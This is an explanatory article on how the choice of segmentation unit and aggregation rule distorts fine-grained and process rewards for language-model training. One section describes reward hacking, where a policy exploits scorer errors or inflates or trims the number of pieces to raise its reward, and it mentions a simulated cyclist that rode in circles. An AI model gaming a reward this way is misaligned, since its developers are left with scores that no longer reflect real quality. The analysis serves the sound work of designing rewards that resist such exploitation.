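# How the choice of segmentation unit distorts fine-grained reward signals

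## What is a fine-grained reward, and where does the unit come in?

A fine-grained reward is a training signal that scores a language model's output piece by piece, rather than giving the whole output one score, as an ordinary reward does. Before scoring, someone has to choose the unit of segmentation (or "unit" for short), which is the kind of piece that receives its own score. A unit could be a sentence, a line of a calculation, or a single factual statement taken from a longer sentence.

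That decision changes the reward, even though it looks like preprocessing. The same text can score well under one segmentation and badly under another. A model trained on the score may then drift towards whatever length, style or number of steps the segmentation favours.

### Training on a reward

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Once it has learned to predict text in general, developers shape its behaviour in a stage called post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the central step as sampling outputs and rating them with a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe a loop of sampling outputs, evaluating each one, and updating the model to raise the expected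 score. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and the score the reward.

The simplest version of the update follows this gradient:

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(y_i)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is one of $m$ sampled outputs, $x_i$ is its prompt, $R(y_i)$ is its reward, and $\pi(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the policy gave that output. A step along the gradient makes high-reward outputs more likely. Practical versions subtract a baseline, so that below-average outputs become less likely, and add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Xiao and Zhu point out that training doesn't require differentiating $R$, so any procedure that returns a number can supply the reward. That procedure can be a neural network, a maths checker, or a chain of programs that splits an answer into statements and looks each one up.

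In the formula, $R(y_i)$ multiplies the log-probability of the entire output, so good and bad passages get the same weight. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, observes that GRPO, a popular training algorithm, gives every token in an output the same credit in this way. Zhang calls this crude but workable for short outputs, but outputs are now often long. A grade-school maths solution runs to about 500 tokens, a solution to a hard competition problem to between 10,000 and 30,000 or more, and an AI agent that uses tools over many turns can pass 100,000. If such an agent makes one wrong tool call on its third turn and fails, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

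Single scores have still worked well, and Xiao and Zhu suggest two reasons. Training spreads the final reward back over earlier tokens, so the signal is less sparse than it looks. Human judgments of a finished text also tend to be informative and accurate because the judge has seen all of it. Fine-grained rewards show which part of a text is good or bad, but judging a fragment loses some of that information and accuracy, and how much is lost depends partly on the fragment.

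### Four parts, and one answer that goes through them

Every fine-grained reward has a segmenter, a scorer, an aggregation rule, and a way to assign the result to tokens. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu et al., 2023) has an example that shows all four. A user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes, and the model answers in two sentences. One wrongly states that water takes longer to boil there. The other gives water's lower boiling temperature at altitude as the reason, and it is right about the temperature. In the illustration, a conventional reward model gives the whole answer a score of −0.35, and nobody could tell from that score which sentence was wrong.

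The segmenter is the rule or model that cuts the output into units. Wu and colleagues used spaCy, a standard language-processing library, to find sentence boundaries, and here it finds two sentences. Some segmenters also rewrite the text. A claim extractor, usually a prompted language model, turns a text into a list of short factual statements, which need not appear word for word in the original.

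The scorer gives each unit a score. In this example, the factuality scorer is a classifier trained on human error annotations. It returns +1 for a sentence without a factual error and −1 for a sentence with one. After multiplying by a weight of 0.5, the sentence about time gets −0.5 and the sentence about temperature gets +0.5. The classifier's input includes the question, some reference passages and the full answer with a marker before each sentence, so it scores each sentence in context. A checker that receives one extracted claim and an encyclopedia article has much less context.

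The aggregation rule turns the unit scores into one reward. Xiao and Zhu write the usual case as a sum over the $n$ pieces $\bar y_1, \dots, \bar y_n$ of the output $y$:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} r(x, y, \bar y_k)$$

The rewards for the boiling-water answer have a sum and mean of 0 and a minimum of −0.5, so the answer counts as neutral or bad depending on which formula combines them.

The placement of a reward determines which tokens it affects. Wu and colleagues put each sentence's reward on the last token of that sentence. Training credits a token with the rewards at or after its position, since a token cannot affect earlier rewards. Tokens in the false sentence therefore receive −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, while tokens in the other sentence receive +0.5. If the total is placed on the final token instead, every token receives 0, and the information about which sentence was false is lost. Real systems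 also discount later rewards and subtract a predicted baseline, which this arithmetic leaves out.

In the full example, the reward also includes a relevance score and a completeness score. Wu and colleagues scored relevance on parts of sentences, factuality on sentences, and completeness on the whole response, so a single reward used three units. They chose the smaller two because annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence, or part of one, contained an error.

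### The units

Most of the examples below come from one sentence: "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes."

| Unit | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A word or fragment of a word, the smallest item the model writes | "Warsaw" |
| Clause | A part of a sentence, in practice often the text between two commas or semicolons | "who was born in Warsaw" |
| Sentence | The text up to a full stop or similar mark | The Curie sentence |
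| Atomic claim | A short statement meant to carry one piece of information that a reader can check alone | "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." |
| Reasoning step | One move in a worked solution, often one line | "So the denominator is 3x − 7." |
| Whole response | Everything the model wrote for the prompt | A full biography of Curie |

These units are less uniform than their names suggest. Wu and colleagues divided sentences into parts by splitting at commas and semicolons. One of their sample outputs contains the sentence "The most common gas, by dry air volume, is nitrogen." Their rule splits it into three pieces, none of which is a grammatical clause. The number of atomic claims per sentence also varies widely. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 per sentence in the ChatGPT output they studied.

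There is also no default unit. Xiao and Zhu mention chunks of equal length, boundaries that follow sentences or topics, and boundaries where the score changes sharply. They warn that fixed-length chunks may not line up with the content, but otherwise leave the choice to the developer.

### Where units matter most

Claim-based factuality rewards are one of two lines of research that depend heavily on the unit. They go back to Min and colleagues, whose FActScore metric breaks a text into atomic claims and reports factual precision, the share of those claims that a source such as Wikipedia supports. FActScore was built to evaluate models, but within a year it was also being used to train them. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) trained one model on FActScore's output to split a response into facts, and another to predict whether each fact was true.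 It then combined the predictions into a single reward for the whole response, so the reward was coarser than the scoring.

Process rewards for reasoning go back to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), which compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on the final answer alone. Both kinds gave similar rates of wrong answers, but correct reasoning required step feedback or a learned reward model that imitated it. A model that scores each step is called a process reward model (PRM). *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained a much larger PRM on 800,000 human labels, treating each line of a solution as a step.

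Step scores are attractive because they show where a solution went wrong. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) list a denser signal and more control as advantages of process rewards. One drawback they list is that the reward is hard to define, because it is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct and how far it advances the solution.

### Reward hacking

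Any reward is a stand-in for what the developers want. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Xiao and Zhu compare it to a student who earns points for finished homework and copies the solutions from the internet. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly, as training that moves probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy reward $\tilde r$ while the true objective $r^*$ gets worse. Early in training, the two usually rise together. Under stronger optimisation, the policy reaches kinds of text that were rare in the scorer's training data, and surface features such as length start to dominate the score.

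None of this requires intent, because the gradient above strengthens whatever goes along with a high $R$, including measurement artifacts. Fine-grained rewards leave more room for these artifacts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that each component added to a reward gives the policy another surface to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) raises this concern about PRMs, whose systematic errors a policy can exploit without reasoning any better. A segmenter is also such a component. A policy can gain by producing more pieces if the reward is a sum of positive scores, or fewer if every extra piece is another chance to lose reward.

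### Three sources of distortion

Re-segmentation means cutting the same text again with a different unit or segmenter. If this changes the reward, the change can come from the cut itself, from how the scorer handles pieces of a different size, or from the aggregation rule.

The choice of unit alone can change the score, even when the scorer makes no mistakes. If the Curie sentence said "three" instead of "two", it would be false, so its factual precision would be 0 with sentences as units. With atomic claims as units, the birthplace would be right and the number of prizes wrong, so its factual precision would be one half. Neither is the one true score, because they measure different things, the share of true sentences and the share of true claims.

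Scorers make mistakes, though, and their verdicts can depend on how much text they get. A scorer that reads the second sentence of the boiling-water answer after the first may well mark it wrong, because a lower boiling point is no reason for water to take longer. A scorer that receives only the extracted claim "water boils at a lower temperature at higher altitudes" should mark it right. The factuality scorer of Wu and colleagues judged 77.8% of sentences correctly, and its mistakes were often on sentences that condensed the reference passages instead of copying from them. A segmenter that rewrites text can therefore change the scores even when the facts stay the same.

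The aggregation rule can make a solution's score depend on the number of pieces. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. If every step has probability 0.95, a ten-step solution scores about 0.60 and a twenty-step solution about 0.36, whereas taking the minimum gives 0.95 for both. Lightman and colleagues acknowledged that the product creates a slight bias against solutions with more steps. The bias hardly mattered in their tests. When they picked the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, the chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. But they only chose among finished solutions and never trained the generator on these scores, so no optimisation pressure acted on the number of steps.

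In practice the three sources are hard to separate. Replacing one claim extractor with another changes the number of claims, the wording the scorer reads, and the denominator of the mean. To find out which of these changed the reward, an experimenter has to hold the other two constant.

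## Why does the same text earn a different reward when it is cut differently?

Suppose for now that the scorer never makes a mistake, so only the cut and the aggregation rule can change the reward. The text is a two-sentence biography: "Ada Lovelace, born in London in 1815, was a mathematician who worked with Charles Babbage. She died in Paris." Everything in it is true except the last statement, since Lovelace died in London.

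A piece scores 1 if everything in it is true and 0 if anything in it is false, and the reward is the mean of these scores. In the text "Ada Lovelace was a mathematician, born in London in 1815, who worked with Charles Babbage. She died in Paris", only the place of death is wrong. The text earns 0 as a single piece, 1/2 as two sentences and 3/4 as four clauses. A claim extractor would separate the place of birth from the year, which makes five claims and a reward of 4/5. Some extractors also list what a claim implies, here "Lovelace was born" and "Lovelace died". Both are true, although the second comes from the false sentence, and they raise the reward to 6/7.

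| Cut | Pieces | True pieces | Mean of 1s and 0s | Sum of +1s and −1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sentences | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Clauses | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | +2 |
| Atomic claims | 5 | 4 | 4/5 | +3 |
| Atomic claims plus the two implied ones | 7 | 6 | 6/7 | +5 |

The last column shows the total score, with +1 for each true piece and −1 for each false one. The same biography's total is negative, zero or positive, depending on the row.

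When the unit is the sentence, a writer can get the same effect by changing the punctuation. If the two sentences are joined with "and", the text becomes one false sentence, with a mean of 0 and a sum of −1. If the same content is written as five short sentences, the mean is 4/5 and the sum is +3. With atomic claims as units, all three versions have a mean of 4/5, provided that the extractor returns the same five claims each time. The reward then depends on how the extractor divides the text instead of on where the full stops are.

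Real data show the same pattern. PRM800K is the set of human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), 73.1% of its steps are correct but only 14.2% of its full solutions are. Grading whole solutions therefore gives the same data a much lower average score than grading steps.

### What each rule does with an extra piece

The next table takes the same five cuts through four more rules. The F1@K column sets K to 5.

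| Cut | Length-weighted mean | Minimum | F1@5 | S/(1+T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentences | 0.79 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Clauses | 0.79 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Atomic claims | 0.82 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Atomic claims plus the two implied ones | 0.86 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

**Mean.** Suppose $n$ pieces have mean $M$, and a segmenter splits one of them, with score $s$, into $m$ pieces that all keep the score $s$. The new mean $M'$ differs from the old one by

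$$M' - M = \frac{(m-1)(s-M)}{n+m-1}.$$

Splitting a piece that scores above the mean raises the reward, and splitting one that scores below it lowers the reward. Splitting the first Lovelace sentence into four claims adds 3 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.3, which raises the reward from 1/2 to 4/5. If the second sentence were "She died in Paris in 1860", splitting it into two false claims would lower the claim score from 4/5 to 4/6, while the sentence score would stay at 1/2. If every piece splits into the same number of parts and each part keeps its verdict, the mean doesn't change. Uneven splitting can change it, and dense sentences usually split into more claims than plain ones.

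Averaging also gives partial credit for good steps in a bad argument. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) ranked language models on mathematical reasoning by the mean of a PRM's step scores, and the last-placed model scored about 77% as high as the top model. On a separate score that penalized the first error and bad formatting, scores fell by about 52% from top to bottom.

A **length-weighted mean** counts each piece in proportion to its words. The first Lovelace sentence has 15 words and the second has 4, so the sentence score is 15/19, or 0.79. The first three clauses cover the same 15 words, so the clause score is also 0.79. Splitting a piece doesn't change the score if every part keeps the verdict of the whole. But weighting can't repair a piece that mixes true and false material, which is why the whole text still earns 0. The rule also stops working once an extractor rewrites the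 text, because the weights then depend on the extractor's phrasing. "Ada Lovelace was born in 1815" has six words, while the original used two for the same information. A true sentence also gets twice the weight if it takes twice as many words, so the rule can reward wordiness.

When the reward is the sum of the piece scores, splitting a piece with score $s$ into $m$ pieces with the same score changes the reward by $(m-1)s$. If true pieces score +1 and false pieces score −1, an answer with $T$ pieces, of which a share $P$ are true, has a sum of $T(2P-1)$. Uniform splitting raises $T$ and leaves $P$ unchanged, so it increases the reward without limit for any answer that is more than half true and lowers it for any answer that is less than half true. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly warns that, for agents, bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer runs or a later finish.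 In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum with a minimum when they trained on step scores, partly because the range of a sum grows with the number of steps and the range of a minimum doesn't.

The minimum score is 0 in every row of the table because every cut leaves the error in at least one piece. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared the product, minimum, maximum and mean of step scores as ways to choose among finished solutions. The mean did slightly better, but the paper uses the minimum by default because a single error invalidates a proof.

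This stability depends on the scorer being perfect. If we correct the biography to say that Lovelace died in London, every piece is true. But if the scorer wrongly rejects 10% of true pieces, independently of each other, the text gets full marks with probability 0.90 as one piece, 0.81 as two sentences, 0.59 as five claims and 0.48 as seven. The probability falls because the reward is the lowest score of any piece, so one wrong rejection is enough to lower it, and each extra piece adds another chance of one.

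**Product and geometric mean.** Lightman and colleagues multiplied step probabilities, which in practice penalises extra steps. If a step that deserves 0.95 is split in two, each half should get about 0.975, because the probability that both are right is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The product then stays at about 0.95, but it falls to about 0.90 if the scorer gives each half 0.95 again. The geometric mean, which takes the $n$-th root of the product, removes this penalty, though like the ordinary mean it lets good steps dilute a bad one.

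*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compares the product and the geometric mean on the same step scores. For each maths problem, Zheng used each rule to pick the highest-scoring solution from a pool of 32. With a Qwen scorer, the two rules picked different solutions on 121 of 500 grade-school problems and on 216 of 500 harder ones. Accuracy hardly differed, with 447 correct for both rules on the first set and 372 against 369 on the second. Zheng then deleted one step from a solution, kept its final answer, rescored it, and put it in the pool in place of another candidate. This changed the product's choice more often than the geometric mean's in all 14 combinations of seven scorers and two benchmarks, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The gap ranged from 0.7 to 26.7 points and was statistically significant in 11 combinations. These results concern selection among finished solutions, not training.

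**F1@K.** A factuality score based on precision alone gives full marks to a single true claim, so evaluators add a recall term. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, a metric that extracts claims and checks them against web search results, use a formula from an earlier metric called SAFE. If evidence supports $S$ of the $T$ extracted claims, then

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K},$$

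with $F_1@K = 0$ when $S = 0$. $K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. Some algebra turns this into

$$F_1@K=\frac{2S}{T+\max(S,K)},$$

which makes the effect of the cut easier to see. Take an answer with 10 claims, all true, and $K = 20$. Precision is 1, recall is 1/2, and the score is 20/30, or 0.67. Now let the extractor split each claim in two. $S$ and $T$ both become 20, and the score is 40/40, or 1. The mean of the same claims was 1 before and after.

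Extractors do make splits like this. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that Longwood House, the museum in Napoleon's last home, is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. SAFE's extractor split it into four claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." Each claim contains the one before it, so if the full statement is true, one piece of information counts as four supported claims.

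Recomputing $K$ helps only when a new extractor changes every claim count by the same factor. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims the extractor finds in the answers of all tested models, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. If a new extractor doubles every count, it also doubles $K$, and the factor of two cancels. The change doesn't cancel if the extractor splits one model's answers more finely than another's because of their style, or if developers hold $K$ fixed through training while the policy changes how it writes.

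A median $K$ also depends on which models' answers are in the pool. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rescored identical responses using values of $K$ from different pools of models. Biographies from an untrained Llama model scored 0.442 at $K = 5$ and 0.331 at $K = 29$. The value of 5 came from a pool of twelve models, five of which were variants of a single model that answered in a few words.

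**S/(1+T).** Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use this fraction as the precision term of a reward that also pays for detail and relevance. They added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. It has a side effect, which Amatya and colleagues make visible by rewriting the term as

$$\frac{S}{1+T}=P\cdot\frac{T}{1+T}.$$

At a fixed precision, the reward rises with the number of claims. An answer with 80% of its claims supported earns 0.67 with 5 claims, 0.73 with 10 and 0.78 with 50. Adding a supported claim always raises the reward, even when every claim is already supported, whereas the plain mean would stay at 1. The gain shrinks quickly as the number of claims grows, so the bias is strongest for short answers.

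### Totals that ignore the cut

Some rewards give the same total for every cut. Write $F(a,b)$ for the reward of the stretch of text from point $a$ to point $b$, given everything before it, and add up the stretches. An extra cut at $b$ leaves the total alone exactly when

$$F(a,c)=F(a,b)+F(b,c).$$

Let $a$ be the start of the text, and write $h(x)$ for the reward that everything up to point $x$ would earn as a single piece. The equation then says that $F(b,c)=h(c)-h(b)$. Under a plain sum, then, a reward ignores the cut only if it is the difference between two scores of the text so far. Any such difference will do, because the middle terms cancel:

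$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i)-h(x_{i-1})\big)=h(x_n)-h(x_0).$$

Mathematicians call this telescoping. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) proves it for scoring robots, where an evaluator may sample the same run more or less often, but cautions that the total can be consistent even when the measure of progress is poor.

For the Lovelace text, let $h$ be a model's estimate that the finished biography will contain no error. Suppose $h$ starts at 0.6, rises to 0.8 after the first sentence, and drops to 0 after "She died in Paris." The sentence rewards are +0.2 and −0.8, which sum to −0.6. If we add a cut after "1815", where the estimate is 0.7, the rewards become +0.1, +0.1 and −0.8, which still sum to −0.6.

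Reinforcement learning researchers reached the same formula from a different problem. They often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, which they call reward shaping, and the extra rewards can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment from 1998 in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which extra rewards are safe. They give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pay

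$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes a reward worth less with every step that passes before it arrives. Adding this term leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that every other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original, can change the best policy in some environment.

*ViStep-RL* (2026) gives a compact version of that second half for agents that gather evidence over many steps. A progress reward adds up to zero over any loop if and only if it is a difference of potentials. Rewarding the level of progress at each step, instead of the change, does not meet this condition. An agent that reaches a level of 0.8 on its first step and idles for the rest of a 20-step run receives 16 points, while one that climbs evenly to full completion receives 10.5. Rewarding the level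 also makes the total depend on how the run is cut, because checking the level twice as often roughly doubles the total.

For a language model, the state is the text so far, and shaping theory then offers two separate guarantees: the total reward doesn't depend on where the text is cut, and the added reward doesn't change which policy is optimal. In runs that end, the second guarantee requires the potential of every final state to be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. A reward that keeps the last estimate instead of setting it to zero has only the first guarantee. Its total is the final estimate minus a constant for the prompt, so the policy still learns to write text that the estimator scores highly.

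The credit that individual tokens receive can also change while the total stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps in a loop may carry positive rewards even though looping gains nothing overall. In the Lovelace example, if each piece's reward is placed on its last token, the words between "1815" and the first full stop receive +0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 under the sentence cut. With the extra cut, they receive +0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7.

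### How real step rewards lose the property

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, built a PRM whose rewards add up in this way. They train a reward model on whole responses only, and define its score as

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ is a constant. A language model's log-probability for a text is a sum over its tokens, so the score of any stretch is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Yuan and colleagues define a step's reward as the difference between the scores before and after it, and observe that this works for single tokens as well as for steps.

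Yet when they chose among finished solutions, they scored each one by its lowest step reward, and a minimum over log-ratios depends on where the steps begin and end. Turning the log-ratios into probabilities with a sigmoid, a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, causes a similar problem. The log-ratios of two steps add up to the log-ratio of both together, but their sigmoids don't. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes two methods, one that applies the sigmoid to the log-ratio of everything up to the current step and one that applies it to the current step alone. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in maths solutions, the same type of model averaged 23.8 with the first method and 25.4 with the second.

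Many PRMs instead estimate how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from the current point. Multiplying these estimates makes little sense, since each one already takes the earlier steps into account. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that for these models, the score after the last step picks better solutions than the product or the minimum, while the opposite holds for models trained on human labels or a language model's judgments. Summing the changes in score from step to step also gives the last score, up to a constant, so for these models the more accurate choice is also the one that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

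*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) warns that the exact identity holds only approximately when the estimates come from a limited number of trial runs, as they do here. If the developer makes one estimate at each cut and uses it for the pieces on both sides, the errors at the cuts between pieces cancel. If the developer makes a new estimate for each side, those errors don't cancel, and every extra cut adds noise.

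Discounting per step makes the total reward depend on the segmentation unit even when the estimates are perfect. If we discount the Lovelace differences with $\gamma = 0.9$, the second reward counts for 90% of its value and the third for 81%. The total is 0.2 − 0.72 = −0.52 when the text is cut by sentence, and 0.1 + 0.09 − 0.648 = −0.458 with the additional cut after "1815". The error is in the same place in the text, but the additional cut puts one more step before it, so its penalty is discounted more.

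Ng and colleagues' formula avoids this by building $\gamma$ into the difference. *TACO* (2026), which applies the idea to language models that use tools, shows that if the final state has potential zero, the discounted terms add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, regardless of what happens in between. The shaping total therefore doesn't depend on how the text is divided, but the main reward still does. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 for a correct finished answer is discounted to 0.9 if the answer consists of two steps and to 0.66 if the same text consists of five. Developers can remove this dependence by setting $\gamma$ to 1 or by discounting per token, though per-token discounting makes the reward depend on the length of the text.

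The number of steps can affect the reward even without an explicit discount on the total. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) starts from the difference in average accuracy between adjacent steps. These differences add up to the overall change in accuracy, however the text is cut. Most of them were zero, because a solution often needs several steps before its chances improve. The method therefore looks ahead a limited number of steps for the next real change and passes a decayed share of it back. Cutting the same reasoning into smaller steps may push that change beyond the limit.

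### When every piece must be correct

An all-or-nothing rule accepts a text only if all its pieces are correct. Its result is the same for every cut if a piece counts as correct exactly when all its parts do, and the pieces together make exactly the claims the text makes. The pieces of any cut can then be split until only the smallest parts remain, so the text is accepted exactly when all of those parts are true. The drawback is that a biography with one error and one with forty both earn 0.

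In VeriScore, Song and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the evidence supports all its parts, so "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" needs evidence for the founder, the year and the place. But a claim can also be wrong about how its parts are connected. "Lovelace became a mathematician because she worked with Babbage" contains two true statements and a doubtful "because". If an extractor returns only the two statements, it removes the part that could be wrong, and the reward goes from 0 to 1. Song and colleagues say that a sentence about the precedent set by Andrew Johnson's impeachment can't be broken into atomic claims without losing critical context. When people checked 320 extracted claims against search results, they marked 55% as supported and under 3% as contradicted. For 40%, at least one part had no evidence either way. VeriScore counts those claims as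 unsupported, so one undocumented detail can make a long claim fail. If the same text were cut into several shorter claims, only the one containing that detail would fail.

A scorer can also break the first condition even when its probabilities are consistent. Suppose it gives each of the four true Lovelace claims an independent probability of 0.8 and accepts anything above 0.5. It accepts each claim but rejects the sentence that contains all four, because the probability that they are all true is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Any threshold below 1 has this problem once a piece contains enough claims.

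Language models aren't that consistent in the first place. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes tests by Ghosh and colleagues in which mainstream models checked facts joined by "and", "or" and "if". The models' verdicts on these compound statements were often logically inconsistent.

The second condition fails whenever the extractor's output varies. Amatya and colleagues ran the same scoring pipeline twice on the same responses and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. They also found near-duplicates that differed only in "a" and "an", each of which counted as a supported claim. Duplicating a supported claim doesn't change an all-or-nothing reward, but it raises S/(1+T) and, below the cap, F1@K. An omission is worse, because if one run skips the false claim "Lovelace died in Paris", the all-or-nothing reward for the biography rises from 0 to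 1.

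## How do segmenters and claim extractors decide where to cut, and what do they lose?

Some segmenters only split a text, so joining the pieces gives back the original. Others write new sentences. Both kinds can split the text in the wrong place or separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. Segmenters that write new sentences can also drop information, repeat it or add information that the text never contained.

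### Sentence boundaries

The simplest segmenter ends a sentence at every full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This is unreliable because, as Palmer (1994) explained in *SATZ*, a full stop can also be a decimal point or mark an abbreviation, sometimes while ending a sentence, as in "She moved to the U.S." Most systems of the time handled this with lists of exceptions, which Palmer called brittle and hard to adapt to other kinds of text. Palmer's small trainable program got over 98.5% of the boundaries right in an English corpus of 27,294 sentences. At 98.5% accuracy, if errors are independent, a 30-sentence answer has about a 36% chance of containing at least one wrong boundary.

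Punkt, a sentence splitter from 2006 that is still widely used, learns from unlabelled text which words tend to carry a full stop without ending a sentence, such as "Dr." and "U.S." *Institutional Books* (2026), a pipeline for cleaning up the text of scanned books, ran a modern version of Punkt on 97.9% of its collection.

Language models often write lists, derivations and code, which rules based on punctuation can segment badly. The items of a bulleted list may have no full stops, so a rule that splits only at full stops would treat ten items as one sentence. In a numbered list, the same rule can make "1." a separate sentence. A derivation can run for several lines without a full stop. In code, full stops join names, as in `np.mean(x)`, and a statement usually ends at a line break. Splitting at commas, as Wu and colleagues did to get parts of sentences, would cut *f*(*x*, *y*) in two.

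The meaning of a list item also depends on the line that introduces the list. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be uncheckable advice or a checkable report of what some company did. Only the introductory line shows which is meant, and in a long list that line may fall outside the passage the tool processes.

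Neural splitters are designed to work without punctuation. They estimate how likely a sentence is to end at each position in the text, and cut wherever the estimate passes a threshold. *Segment Any Text* (Frohmann and Sterner, 2024) introduces SaT, a recent splitter trained to rely less on punctuation, with an optional stage that adapts it to unusual material such as song lyrics or legal documents. On eight test corpora, SaT beat every other method tested, including large language models, especially on badly formatted text. Lowering the threshold produces more sentences from the same text, so this setting also affects the reward.

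### Clauses from a parse

A sentence splitter leaves "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" in one piece. To separate its two statements, a program can first run a dependency parser, which links each word to the word it depends on and so marks "Curie" as the subject of "won" and "Prizes" as its object. PredPatt, a rule-based tool, then looks for predicates, which are mostly verbs, and collects the arguments of each one. Here it should find "won" with Curie and the prizes, and "born" with Curie and Warsaw.

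PredPatt can produce claims that are absent from the original sentence, even though its fragments contain almost nothing but words from that sentence and short added strings such as "is/are" for a property and "poss" for possession. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran PredPatt on biographies written by 12 language models and had a GPT-3.5 model turn the fragments into full sentences. A mention of "civil rights" became the claim "Rights are civil". A sentence about the mathematician John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The original sentences supported only 86% of PredPatt's claims. A fact-checker is unlikely to find "Rights are civil" in an encyclopedia article, so it will probably mark the claim as unsupported, and the biography then loses reward for a statement it doesn't contain.

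### Prompted claim extraction

FActScore splits a passage into sentences and prompts a model to break each one into independent claims. The prompt includes worked examples. In the version that Wanner and colleagues tested, seven examples are the same for every sentence, and a retrieval program picks an eighth that resembles the sentence being split. A second model then receives each claim separately, along with passages from Wikipedia, and labels it true or false.

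The examples in the prompt affect the size of the extracted claims more than the instruction does. Two prompts with the same examples and different instructions produced identical lists of claims for the Nash sentence. Cutting the fixed examples from seven to one added only 1.3 claims per biography on average. But when Wanner and colleagues split Min and colleagues' 21 example sentences more finely by hand, the average number of claims supported by the original sentence rose from about 32 to 42.3 per biography.

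FActScore treats every sentence as a set of facts, which suits biographies better than advice or opinion. VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims, using a single prompt that gives the model a sentence and some of its neighbours. The model picks out anything in the sentence that evidence could confirm, splits it into separate claims, and replaces pronouns with names. It returns a list of claims or a note that there are none. SAFE, an earlier extractor, uses several passes to extract claims, rewrite vague references and discard claims that seem irrelevant to the question. According to Amatya and colleagues, Song and colleagues objected that this last filter also discards many verifiable claims.

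Claimify, the extractor that Metropolitansky and Larson built, has four stages:

1. A standard sentence splitter divides the answer. Claimify joins any sentence of fewer than five characters to the next one, which would repair a stray "1.", and attaches some neighbouring sentences as context.
2. A language model drops sentences with nothing verifiable in them and removes the unverifiable parts of the rest.
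3. The model looks for ambiguity. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" may mean that both companies did both, or that each did one. If the context would lead most readers to the same interpretation, the model rewrites the sentence to match. Otherwise Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
4. The model turns what is left into standalone claims, with inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]."

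The filters can remove false statements along with harmless ones. If a false sentence is also ambiguous, Claimify drops it, so it doesn't lower the writer's score.

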